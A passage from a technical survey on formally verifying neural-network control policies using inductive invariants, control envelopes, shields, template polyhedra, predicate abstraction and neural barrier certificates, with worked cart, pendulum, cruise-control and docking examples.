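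The third case is an airship that has to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, its policy flew 30,000 steps without a crash. N³V then took 4.1 hours to find potentially unsafe actions across large parts of the input space and confirm violations in 72 regions. Training drew gusts at random, and the sequences that make the policy fail almost never occur by chance. Teuber and colleagues write that the bottleneck for further case studies is a shortage of networks that are safe over unlimited time.

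### When a safe policy fails the check

A SAT result shows that the policy leaves the envelope, but a safe policy can do that too. For example, the cart's policy is safe but fails the check against two correct envelopes.

Suppose the engineer chooses |x| ≤ 0.9 as the invariant. The envelope then permits only actions with |x + a| ≤ 0.4. A controller that always picks a = −x satisfies this easily, but the policy fails because it moves the cart from 0.9 to 0.45 before the disturbance, which exceeds the 0.4 limit.

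A larger invariant can fail too. With the invariant |x| ≤ 2, the envelope permits any action with |x + a| ≤ 1.5. This is the most permissive rule possible, but the policy still breaks it beyond x ≈ 1.71, where the cart never goes. An engineer who writes the envelope before the network exists has to guess which invariants will fit the policy.

If the check fails, one can revise the envelope, retrain the network, or use a backup controller in the violating regions, as in the cruise-control example. The list of violating regions helps with all three, but it doesn't show whether the policy ever reaches them.

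### Software that designs the envelope

For cruise control, the person had to know the equations of motion, the maximum braking, the longest delay between decisions, and that full braking is always a safe fallback. Identifying the fallback takes the most insight, and software can now sometimes do it. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) starts from a sketch in which the engineer specifies the physics, the available actions and the safety property, but leaves the invariant and the condition for each action blank.

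CESAR treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. The ideal invariant is the set of all states from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. Computing this directly is usually out of reach because the game has no end. So the tool begins with an easier question: from which states can the controller stay safe by repeating a single action forever? For a train that must stop within a distance d, the action is braking, and the answer is d > v²/2B. The condition for accelerating at rate A follows from it:

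d > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

This is the cruise-control rule again, but this time no person had to think of it.

Repeating a single action isn't always enough. In one benchmark, a robot can move only left or down through a corridor with a bend. Repeating one action forever is safe only in the vertical part. If the controller may switch actions once, the invariant also covers most of the horizontal part, provided the corridor is wide enough for the robot to turn in time. CESAR therefore keeps increasing the number of allowed switches until the invariant stops growing or a limit is reached.

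CESAR solved eight benchmarks in 14 to 49 seconds each, and KeYmaera X confirmed every result. In six cases the invariant was the largest possible, though the team computed the optimality tests by hand. A failed network check is more informative when the invariant is the largest possible, because the forbidden action can then lead to a state from which no controller can guarantee safety. The alarm is false only if the policy never reaches a state where it takes that action, as happens for the cart with |x| ≤ 2. CESAR's main limit is its algebra, which can require computation that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

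Numerical methods handle more variables but are not exact. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) compute an invariant with fast floating-point software and then certify it in KeYmaera X. They represent sets as zonotopes, many-sided shapes that a computer can quickly stretch and add. The hard step is proving that one zonotope lies inside another. An ordinary solver finds approximate numbers as evidence of this, and the prover checks them with a margin for rounding. The two examples, a moving mass and a jet engine, have only two state variables each. The team checked the containment by eye, although their theorem would allow a formal proof.

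Other work covers a wider range of system models. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) treats the environment as an opponent, and *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) handles physics that is partly a trained network. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses language models for proof and synthesis.

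### Policies that choose among certified laws

Another approach is to give the network only safe options, so that it doesn't need to be checked. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) do this for a hovering four-rotor drone in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*. Ten times a second, the network picks one of 81 feedback laws instead of setting the motors directly. Each law is a fixed formula that turns the drone's tracking error into a command.

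All 81 laws share one certificate. The tracking error z has 14 components, and the function V(z) = zᵀPz measures its overall size, with a single matrix P for every law. Under law i, the error changes at the rate Aᵢz, plus a bounded push from the changing reference path. The team found a P for which

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ⪯ −Q for every i,

where Q is a positive definite matrix. This means that V falls under every law, except for the effect of the push. A set V ≤ ρ is then an inductive invariant if ρ is large enough to absorb the push. If ρ is also small enough for the set to fit inside the permitted errors, the drone is safe under any sequence of choices, including the random ones that the network makes during training.

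Sharing the certificate is essential. An earlier version, *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), gave each law its own matrix P and claimed safety for every sequence of laws. That doesn't follow, because laws that are stable on their own can be unstable in combination. Suppose one law sends (x, y) to (2y, 0) and another sends it to (0, 2x). Repeating either one brings the system to zero in two steps. Alternating between them takes (0, 1) to (2, 0), then to (0, 4), and the state keeps growing without limit.

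This approach restricts the available actions. On the cart, such a library might contain a = −0.5x, a = −0.75x and a = −x, all of which keep the cart within |x| ≤ 1.2. At x = 0 they all output 0, whereas the envelope permits anything from −0.7 to 0.7. For the drone, the library varies the response speeds by only 20 per cent around a standard setting. When the team tried a wider range, from 0.6 to 1.6 times the standard, every law was still stable, but their calculation found no shared certificate.

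Within these limits, learning improved performance modestly. In simulation, the average hover error was 10.9 millimetres with the learned policy and 13.3 millimetres when the middle law was always used. In a wind of 2 metres per second, the learned policy did worse on one measure, reaching its target on time in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 100 per cent for the fixed law.

### What the proof assumes about the world

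The drone's certificate assumes exact physics, motors that never reach their limits and no sensing delay. With a delay of 60 milliseconds, the certified library stayed safe in every simulated run and the uncertified one in 2 per cent of runs. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, every policy failed. The cruise-control proof depends just as heavily on a braking rate of B = 100, which in metres and seconds is about ten times gravity. At that rate, a car needs about 3 metres to cancel a closing speed of 25 metres per second. At a more realistic rate of 10, it needs about 31 metres.

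In differential dynamic logic, a modeller states an assumption as a test, and the logic discards every run that fails it. Selvaraj and colleagues show how an assumption that is hard to notice can therefore make a faulty controller provably safe. In their driving example, the environment places an obstacle afresh in each round, always with enough room to brake. A car that never brakes can be proved safe, because the environment places the obstacle farther ahead before the car reaches it. Assumptions can also be so strict that they leave no dangerous runs, or no runs at all. The team proves that certain conditions linking the assumptions to the loop invariant rule out both errors.

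Teuber and colleagues use the same kind of test to limit the cruise-control query to gaps up to 100, because the network had no training on larger gaps. The limit is reasonable, but the guarantee no longer applies once the car falls further behind.

Runtime monitors check for such departures while the system operates. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes how ModelPlex derives these monitors from the verified model and proves them correct. A controller monitor checks each action before it takes effect. For the cart, it tests whether |x + a| ≤ 0.7 and substitutes a safe action if not. A network that has passed the envelope check can trigger this monitor only through rounding errors.

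A model monitor checks whether the change between successive sensor readings is possible under the model. For the cart, the test is |x′ − x − a| ≤ 0.5. Suppose the cart is at 1, the policy outputs −0.5, and the next reading is 1.15. The disturbance must have been 0.65, more than the model's limit of 0.5, so the monitor raises an alarm while the cart is still inside |x| ≤ 1.2. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies such monitors earlier in development, to find where a driving simulator and the formal model disagree.

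The two monitors differ in what they can prevent. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that the system can discard a bad decision before it reaches the motors, but can detect a departure from the model only after the departure has had a physical effect. The fallback may then come too late, and its safety proof relies on the model that has just failed. For the ground robots in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), the fallback is to stop, which at least keeps the robot from driving into an obstacle, but a drone in unexpected wind has no equally simple fallback.

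## Templates: a person chooses the shape, a solver finds the numbers

An engineer may know roughly what an invariant looks like without being able to write it down in full. A template fixes the shape and leaves the numbers open, as |x| ≤ c does for the cart. The templates in whiRL 2.0 have one unknown number and describe single decisions. Other templates have dozens or thousands of unknowns and describe sets that the system cannot leave. The shape can be a polynomial inequality, a polyhedron whose faces point in fixed directions, or a combination of yes-or-no conditions.

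### Polynomial sketches

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, describe the invariant with a polynomial E in the state variables. The invariant is the set of states where E ≤ 0. The user chooses the highest degree, and a solver looks for coefficients that meet three conditions:

- E(s) > 0 for every bad state s.
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
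- E(s′) ≤ E(s) for every step from s to s′.

Every run starts with E at or below zero, and E never rises, so no run reaches a bad state. Such a function is called a barrier certificate.

The running example is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller has to keep upright. The state consists of the angle η and the angular velocity ω. Both start between −20 and 20 degrees, and the pendulum is unsafe once either reaches 90. If E has degree 4, it has 15 terms, from η⁴ and η³ω down to a constant, so the solver must find 15 numbers.

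Binary search could not reliably find one number for the cart, because a failed check did not show which way to move. The polynomial search avoids this problem because all three conditions are linear in the coefficients. If two sets of coefficients meet the conditions, so does their average. The solutions therefore form a convex region, which standard optimisation methods can search efficiently. The solver ensures that an inequality holds everywhere by writing the difference between its two sides as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative.

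The disadvantage is that "E never rises" is stricter than consecution, since it also applies to steps that stay well inside the set. If the cart follows the rule a = −0.5x without disturbance, E(x) = x² − 1.44 works because each step lowers it by 0.75x². With the disturbance, no polynomial of any degree works. The cart can move from any position in |x| ≤ 0.5 to 0 in one step, and from 0 to any position in |x| ≤ 0.5, so E must have the same value throughout that interval. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so it cannot separate the start from the bad states.

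A common variant requires E(s′) ≤ ½E(s). This condition still keeps E from rising above zero and is still linear in the coefficients. For the cart with E(x) = x² − 1.44 and w = 0.5, the right side exceeds the left by 0.25(x − 1)² + 0.22, which is a sum of squares. For w = −0.5, the difference is the same except that (x + 1)² replaces (x − 1)².

### A proof about an imitation

The solver accepts only polynomials, which rules out a ReLU network. Zhu and colleagues therefore prove safety for a much simpler program that imitates the network. The user supplies a second sketch for this program, such as θ₁η + θ₂ω for the pendulum. The software starts with θ₁ and θ₂ at 0, tries small random changes, and runs each version in simulation. It scores each version by how closely its actions match the network's, with a large penalty for unsafe states. For the pendulum, it finds −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes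 against both the lean and the movement.

If the solver finds no suitable E, the program may still be safe, and there is no failing step to learn from. The tool responds by making the problem easier:

1. Pick a starting state that no proved program covers yet.
2. Fit a program to the network for starting states around it, at first the whole starting region, and look for an invariant.
3. If there is one, store the program with its invariant and return to step 1.
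4. If not, halve the radius of the region and return to step 2.

The loop ends when the stored invariants cover every starting state. This may never happen, because the regions can keep shrinking. The loop's "counterexamples" are starting states without a proof, not counterexamples to induction.

On the Duffing oscillator, a spring whose force grows with the cube of its displacement, the loop needed two rounds. The position x starts between −2.5 and 2.5 and the velocity y between −2 and 2, and both must stay between −5 and 5. The first program, 0.39x − 1.41y, had a degree-4 invariant that covered most of the starting region but not the state x = 2.249, y = 2. The invariant of the second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, covered the rest. The final controller uses the first program inside the first invariant and the second program elsewhere. Each program keeps the system inside its own invariant, so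 the union of the two invariants is also inductive.

### The program as a shield

This does not prove anything about the network, which may act differently from the program that imitates it. So the network runs with the program as a shield. Like a ModelPlex controller monitor, the shield checks each action before it takes effect. If the predicted next state is outside the invariant, the shield substitutes the program's action, which is always safe because the invariant is inductive for the program.

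Under the rule a = −0.5x, the interval |x| ≤ 2 is inductive, because a cart at 2 moves to at most 1.5. At x = 1.8 the network outputs 0, and a disturbance of 0.5 would take the cart to 2.3. The shield substitutes −0.9, which keeps the cart within 1.4. The network and shield together are safe from anywhere in |x| ≤ 2, whereas the network alone has no inductive interval |x| ≤ c with c above 1.6. This works only if the shield checks every possible disturbance, but the published pseudocode tests only one predicted state.

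In a stricter version of the pendulum problem, with a limit of 30 degrees, the network alone failed 41 times in 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. The shield prevented every failure and overrode only 414 of the 5 million decisions. With a limit of 23 degrees, one linear rule was no longer enough, and the tool produced a program with three linear rules.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems in all, with 2 to 18 variables. In seven of them the network never failed and the shield never intervened. These are the results for the other eight, where the last column is the extra running time:

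| System | Variables | Failures without shield | Interventions | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% |
| Pendulum (23 degrees) | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.7% |
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2% |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

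In the oscillator with filter, about a quarter of the interventions were unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for unsafe states, which made the program act more cautiously, and less like the network, when the network behaved badly.

The network is still worth keeping once there is a proved program, because it performs better. The shielded network settled the cart-pole in 681 steps on average, while the program alone took 1,913. The network also helps to find the program. When the team limited the pendulum's control action to between −1 and 1, reinforcement learning failed to find a safe linear rule directly, but imitating a trained network produced one quickly.

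A shield is also faster to replace than a network. A larger network trained on the original pendulum failed 77 times when the pendulum was made 0.3 kg heavier. Computing a new shield took 581 seconds, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds. The new shield prevented every failure, though it intervened 8,748 times.

### Choosing the degree

If the degree is too low, there may be no suitable polynomial. For the pendulum, the solver found no degree-2 invariant within two hours, but it found one in about 23 seconds at both degree 4 and degree 8. If the degree is too high, there are too many coefficients for the solver to find in time. For the 16 variables of the 8-car platoon, a full polynomial has 153 terms at degree 2, 4,845 at degree 4 and 735,471 at degree 8. The solver took 173 seconds at degree 2 and 540 at degree 4, and ran out of time at degree 8.

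Polynomials of higher degree tend to allow larger invariants, so the shield intervenes less often, but they take longer to evaluate, and the shield has to evaluate the polynomial at every step. For the self-driving car, going from degree 4 to 8 cut interventions by 4 per cent and raised the overhead from 7 to 27 per cent. A user can try a few degrees in turn, or replace the polynomial with a trained neural network, which has no degree to choose.

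The proof also depends on simplified physics. Zhu and colleagues replace functions such as sine with polynomial approximations and treat motion as a series of straight steps of 0.01 seconds. They acknowledge that these steps can be a poor approximation when the dynamics are highly nonlinear.

### Polyhedra with fixed face directions

In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) verify the network itself, without an imitation or a shield. Their template is a list of directions. In each direction, the software finds how far a set of states extends and places a flat face there. A box uses only the axis directions, while an octagon adds diagonals, which bound the sums and differences of pairs of variables.

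The software begins with the initial states and computes polyhedra that contain every state the system can reach after one step, then two, and so on. To place one face, it solves a mixed-integer linear program to find the next state that lies farthest in the chosen direction, starting from any state in the current polyhedron where the network picks a given action. Each ReLU adds a variable that is 0 when the neuron is on and 1 when it is off.

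The process stops when the latest polyhedra lie inside the earlier ones. The union of all the polyhedra is then an inductive invariant, because it contains the initial states and every step from a state inside it stays inside it. If the union contains no bad state, the system is safe for unlimited time.

On the cart, the process would never stop, because the computed intervals keep growing, reaching 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. It does stop if the software uses less precision and rounds every bound up to the next tenth. The intervals then reach 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 again, which gives the inductive set |x| ≤ 1. A useful template therefore has to be loose enough for the growth to stop but tight enough to exclude the bad states.

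Adaptive cruise control shows how hard it can be to achieve both. The lead car drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the policy either accelerates or brakes the rear car at 1 metre per second squared. Boxes fail because they bound each car's position separately. Suppose the lead car is between 100 and 140 metres along the road, and the rear car is always exactly 30 metres behind it. A box can only limit the rear car to between 70 and 110 metres, so it includes states in which the cars have collided.

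Octagons bound the gap between the cars, but they also bound the distance the cars have driven. That distance increases forever, so the octagons never stop growing. Bacci and colleagues therefore designed a template that bounds the gap, the difference in speed, the lead car's speed and the other car's acceleration, but not the positions. A person had to recognise that the cars' positions on the road do not matter.

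### Results on three control problems

The team used networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, or 32 for the bouncing ball, and allowed 300 seconds per policy. The steps and times below are averages over the successful proofs:

| Problem | Template | Proved safe | Steps until growth stopped | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s |
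| Cruise control, exact sensors | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

The cart-pole is a pole balanced on a moving cart, and it is unsafe once the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees. Boxes and octagons over all four variables failed for every policy. An octagon over only the pole's angle and angular velocity worked. Because this template leaves out the cart's position, the proof does not limit how far the cart can roll, whereas the standard version of the problem does.

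A failed proof does not show that a policy is unsafe, because the method returns a polyhedron that overlaps the bad states or times out, without finding an unsafe run. Bacci and colleagues interpret the drop from 20 proofs to 5 as a sign that few cruise-control policies remain safe with imprecise sensors, but some of the 17 unproved policies may be safe and need only a better template or more time to prove.

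The team also tried a simpler method based on range analysis, which examines the network in isolation to find the ranges of observations for which each action is possible, then uses these ranges as switching rules in the environment model. It failed on every policy, probably for the same reason that separate bounds failed on the cart. A policy might accelerate only when the gap is large for the current speed, but separate ranges for gap and speed lose that relationship, so the model allows the car to accelerate when it should brake.

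The same custom template worked for every policy for a given problem, so an engineer can reuse it after retraining the policy. But if a template fails, the engineer has to work out why, because the team left automatic refinement to future work.

### Grouping states by yes-or-no conditions

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) applies a long-established software verification technique to neural policies. It studies planning problems in which every variable is a whole number in a limited range, the policy picks one action from a list, and the environment may respond in several ways.

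The template is a set of predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "x is at least 3". States that satisfy the same predicates form a group. The software links group A to group B if the policy's action in at least one state in A can lead to a state in B. It then follows the links from every group that contains an initial state.

Together, the groups that the software reaches form an inductive invariant. They contain all the initial states. If the system moves from a state in one of these groups to a new state, that move creates a link to the new state's group, so the software has reached that group too. If no reached group contains a bad state, the policy is safe.

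The same idea works on the cart, where the predicates |x| ≤ 0.9 and |x| ≤ 2 give three groups: up to 0.9, from 0.9 to 2, and beyond 2. The cart can move from 0.9 to 0.95, which links the inner group to the middle one, and from 2 to 3, which links the middle group to the unsafe one. The software therefore finds a path to the unsafe group, but no real run follows it, because no run gets from 0.95 to 2. Adding the predicate |x| ≤ 1.2 splits the middle group. The software then finds that the cart can reach only the groups up to 1.2, and their union is the invariant |x| ≤ 1.2.

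Each link requires a query about only one copy of the network, whereas bounded model checking needs a copy for every step. The difficulty is that n predicates can produce up to 2ⁿ groups. With too few predicates, however, the groups are large and the queries about the network become slow. In the experiments, the running time was usually lowest with an intermediate number of predicates.

At first, a person had to supply the predicates. For a block-stacking problem, the software proved the whole policy safe once it had every predicate except those about the cost of moves. For a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 groups of starting states safe. On these problems, listing every reachable state exhausted the 4 GB of memory, and bounded checking got no further than seven steps. But on a small racing game, the software proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state. Listing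 the reachable states of that game took less than a second.

### Finding the predicates from false alarms

*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) removed the need for a person to supply the predicates. The software starts with none. When it finds a path through the groups to a bad state, it tries to turn the path into a real run. If it succeeds, the policy is unsafe. If not, the path is a false alarm, and the software adds predicates to rule it out.

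A false alarm can have two causes. The environment may not allow the sequence of actions, which is a familiar problem in software verification, or the environment may allow it but the policy would choose a different action. Suppose the path requires the policy to move left, but a real run reaches a state with x = 2, where the policy moves right. The path includes the left move because the policy does move left in another state in the same group, where x = 5. The software adds the predicate x < 5 to separate the two states. It also traces this condition back through the earlier actions to split the groups along the path.

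Every round splits at least one group, and the number of states is finite, so the loop must eventually end with either a proof or a real unsafe run. But on the larger problems, time runs out first. Of 27 policies with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons, the software proved 14 safe and 6 unsafe within 12 hours each, and left 7 undecided. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv, with the network encoded in its input language, proved none safe, although it found unsafe runs for the same six policies and was faster on three of them.

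The team puts the practical limit at around 80 predicates, with some exceptions. The largest successful proof, for a tile-puzzle policy with 64 neurons per layer, used 128 predicates and took nearly 12 hours.

Choosing predicates more carefully has not helped much so far. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a network verifier to find which variables influence the policy's choice, and split groups only on those. Over ten repetitions on each of 18 policies, no strategy was consistently best. On half of the policies, picking variables and split points at random took within a factor of ten of the best strategy's time.

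### Policies that were safe because they stalled

In early versions of this work, a policy could pick an action that was impossible in the current state, such as sliding a tile off the board. The run then ended, so it couldn't go on to reach a bad state. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) made the policy choose the highest-rated action among the possible ones. With this change, two tile-puzzle policies that had safety proofs from the year before turned out to be unsafe.

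The old proofs were correct for the model as written, but the model let the policies avoid danger by doing nothing. Most users would want a stricter version that rules this out, but it is harder to check because each choice then depends on which other actions are possible. A direct implementation solved only the smallest problems. Better encodings made some checks up to a thousand times faster, and the software found 8 of the 27 policies safe and 10 unsafe, leaving 9 undecided.

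### When the environment is random

An inductive invariant can't prove a system safe if the system has any chance of reaching a bad state, because the invariant would have to contain that state. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) therefore bounds the probability of reaching a bad state instead. In its block-stacking problem, for example, a block may drop onto the table, and having too many blocks on the table is unsafe.

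The groups give an upper bound on the worst-case probability of reaching a bad state, because they allow every real run and some impossible ones. Unsafe paths that the software has confirmed as real give a lower bound. The loop adds predicates until the two bounds are within 0.05 of each other. For one policy that stacks four blocks, the loop took about two hours to show that the probability lies between 0.17 and 0.19.

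The loop finished for 16 of 32 test cases. In ten of the 16, the worst-case probability of an unsafe state was at least 0.95, so most of the complete answers concern very unsafe policies. For ten of the unfinished cases, the software established only that this probability is at least 0.1. Finding a single path to a bad state is no longer enough, because the software may have to add up the probabilities of many unlikely paths. In eight cases, it collected more than 10,000 paths. Only one of the existing probabilistic model checkers solved any of the cases, and it solved just one.

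### How the templates compare

| | Polynomial sketch | Template polyhedra | Predicate abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person supplies | degree and program sketch | face directions | nothing beyond the model and property, since 2023 |
| State variables | continuous | continuous | whole numbers in limited ranges |
| Proof covers | imitation program plus shield | the network | the network |
| If the shape is wrong | no solution, or too many coefficients | overlap with bad states, or endless growth | a false alarm that leads to new predicates |

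Different invariants are simplest to express with different templates. The stopping-distance rule of Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2Bp > v², has a curved boundary that a polynomial of degree 2 can match exactly. Polyhedra would need many flat pieces to approximate it, and predicates about single variables would need many cuts. Two boxes can exactly describe a corridor with a bend, but a single polynomial of low degree fits the corner badly.

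Predicates are the most flexible, because enough of them can describe any set of states in a finite system. This flexibility also lets the software repair its own template. When polynomials or polyhedra fail, the system may be unsafe, the shape may be wrong, or the solver may have needed more time, and the user has to guess which.

The method that needs the least input from its user therefore also applies to the narrowest range of systems. Predicates can group infinitely many states, as they do on the cart, but refinement is guaranteed to end only when the number of states is finite. Vinzent and colleagues leave continuous variables to future work. An engineer could first replace a physical system with a finite model, but the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls it unrealistic in most cases to expect such a model to be faithful, and adds that these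 models tend to explode in size.

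## Training a neural network to be the invariant

A neural network can represent invariants of many more shapes than a polynomial of fixed degree can. In the methods below, a network separate from the policy maps each state to a number, and the invariant is the set of states where that number is zero or less. The methods train this network on sampled states, then use a verifier to check whether it proves the property.

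### Barrier certificates as networks

The trained function B is a barrier certificate. Like the polynomials of Zhu and colleagues, it must be zero or less on initial states and positive on bad ones. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, write the condition on steps in a general form:

B(x′) ≤ λB(x) for every safe state x,

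where x′ is the next state and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

With λ = 1, B may never rise, which no polynomial can manage for the disturbed cart. A small ReLU network can:

B(x) = ReLU(|x| − 1) − ReLU(|x| − 1.6) − 0.3,

where the network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This function equals −0.3 up to |x| = 1, climbs to 0.3 at |x| = 1.6, and stays there. The cart can move outward only where B is flat, so no step raises B. The invariant is |x| ≤ 1.3.

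*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang et al., 2024) requires λ to be below 1 and applies the condition to every state. No function can meet these requirements for the cart. A cart at x = 2 can stay at 2, so B(2) ≤ λB(2), which forces B(2) to be zero or less. It can also move to 3, so B(3) must be zero or less too, but 3 is a bad state, where B must be positive. The safety argument uses the condition only where B(x) ≤ 0, and restricting it to those states removes the problem.

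### The learn-and-check loop

Training needs a measure of how badly a candidate breaks the conditions. A typical loss function, a special case of the one in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, adds three averages:

The neural network B is trained to minimize a loss L, which is the sum of three averages: ReLU(B(x) + η₁) over sampled initial states, ReLU(η₂ − B(x)) over sampled bad states, and ReLU(B(x′) − B(x) + η₃) over all samples, where x′ is the state that follows x. The loss is positive if B is above −η₁ at a sampled initial state, is below η₂ at a sampled bad state, or decreases by less than η₃ from any sampled state to the next.

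Each term is zero for a sample that meets its condition by a margin of at least η, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. For example, if η₁ = 0.1, an initial state with B(x) = 0.2 contributes 0.3 to the term's average.

The loop then runs as follows:

1. Sample states and compute the successor of each.
2. Adjust the certificate's weights until the loss is zero or close to it.
3. Have the verifier search the whole state space for a state that breaks one of the conditions.
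4. If there is none, stop with a proof. Otherwise add the violating state to the samples and return to step 2.

A loss of zero shows only that the certificate meets the conditions on the samples, so the proof comes from step 3. For a neural policy, the consecution query contains one copy of the policy and two copies of the certificate, one for the state before the transition and one for the state after it.

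The loop can succeed where binary search failed, on the cart with a disturbance of up to 0.7, for which |x| ≤ c is inductive only when c is between 1.4 and 1.52. The loop keeps every failing step, and each one rules out all the bounds that include its start but not its end:

| Candidate c | Failing step | Bounds ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.25 to 1.325 | from 1.25 up to 1.325 |
| 1.625 | 1.625 to 1.8875 | from 1.625 up to 1.8875 |
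| 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.2 | from 1.0 up to 1.2 |
| 1.45 | none | proof found |

The learner still has to guess, but it never has to repeat a mistake.

However, the learner can keep proposing candidates that fail forever. If it always tries the smallest remaining bound, it goes through 0.5, 0.95, 1.175 and 1.2875, and approaches 1.4 without reaching it. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) notes that the loop need not end when the states are continuous, and proves that a stricter condition on the learner makes it end. In the cart example, suppose the learner has to leave a margin of 0.01 between the end of each recorded step and the edge of the candidate. Every failure then removes at least 0.01 from the range of remaining bounds, and the seventh candidate, about 1.406, passes. However, a margin can also rule out valid certificates.

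Much of the recent work tries to correct more than one state with each counterexample. It is common to add a few points around the counterexample, since a network can fix one point and leave its neighbours wrong. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), which concerns a related kind of certificate, feeds whole regions of violating states back into training and succeeds on complex tasks where training on single points fails. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on sets of states from the start, so a loss of zero itself proves that the certificate is valid.

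### What a failed run shows

*Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (2019) lists three possible outcomes of the loop: it finds a certificate, it proves that none exists, or it runs forever. Gradient descent almost never proves that none exists, because even if the loss stays above zero, other weights might still bring it to zero. Tools such as *Fossil 2.0* (2023) therefore run until they have a proof or reach a time limit.

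As with templates, a timeout is weak evidence against the policy, because the certificate network may be too small, the conditions may be too strict (as with λ below 1 on the cart), or the verifier may be too slow. A violation refutes only the current candidate, so showing that the policy is unsafe still requires a run from an initial state to a bad state.

In principle, a suitable function exists for every safe system. If the step condition applies only where B ≤ 0, B can be −1 on the reachable states and 1 on all others. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) states a theorem of this kind for certificates whose conditions span several steps. But the boundary of the reachable states can be far too intricate to represent with a network that a verifier can handle.

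Some solvers that handle functions like sine work to a small tolerance, so they can report a violation where none exists. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* warns that the loop may then continue after it has already found a valid certificate.

### Docking: a certificate for arrival and safety

The most detailed application to a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning is the spacecraft docking problem, where k-induction had left open whether the deputy ever arrives. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, prove arrival and safety together with what they call a reach-while-avoid certificate. This is a function V with three constants, α > β and ε > 0, such that:

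- V(x) ≤ β for every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state.
- If x is outside the goal and V(x) ≤ β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

A run starts with V at most β, and V only falls until the run reaches the goal, so the run cannot enter an unsafe state before then. Since V has a lower bound, it cannot fall by ε forever, so the run must reach the goal. The conditions do not cover what happens afterwards, which is acceptable if the task ends with docking.

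For the cart, V(x) = |x| is such a certificate, with |x| ≤ 1.5 as the start, |x| ≤ 1.05 as the goal, β = 1.5 and α = 2. While |x| is between 1.05 and 1.5, each step reduces it by at least 0.025, so the cart reaches the goal within 18 steps. The check needs only one copy of the policy. The earlier k-induction proof needed five copies but gave the exact limit of four steps.

The docking certificates give a much looser limit, because Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷. If V ranged from 1 down to −10, they would guarantee docking only within 110 million steps, whereas most of the policies dock within 50 to 60 steps in simulation.

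#### Filtering

Training the network to satisfy all three conditions at once mostly failed. The team therefore wrapped the certificate network in a filter that returns −10 for any goal state and 1.2 for any unsafe state, and calls the network only for the remaining states. With β = 1 and α = 1.00001, the condition on unsafe states holds automatically, so the training loss needs only two terms. The low value for goal states also helps, because an untrained network might give some of them a high value, and a step into the goal could then appear to increase the certificate's value.

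Marabou then checks that every initial state has V ≤ β, and that every step from a non-goal state with V ≤ β avoids the unsafe states and either enters the goal or lowers V by ε.

The loss requires V to fall only at states where V is at most β, so a network that assigns values above β everywhere meets this requirement trivially. Only the penalty on initial states discourages this, and it works only if the data contain enough initial states, so the team had to sample carefully.

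#### Composition

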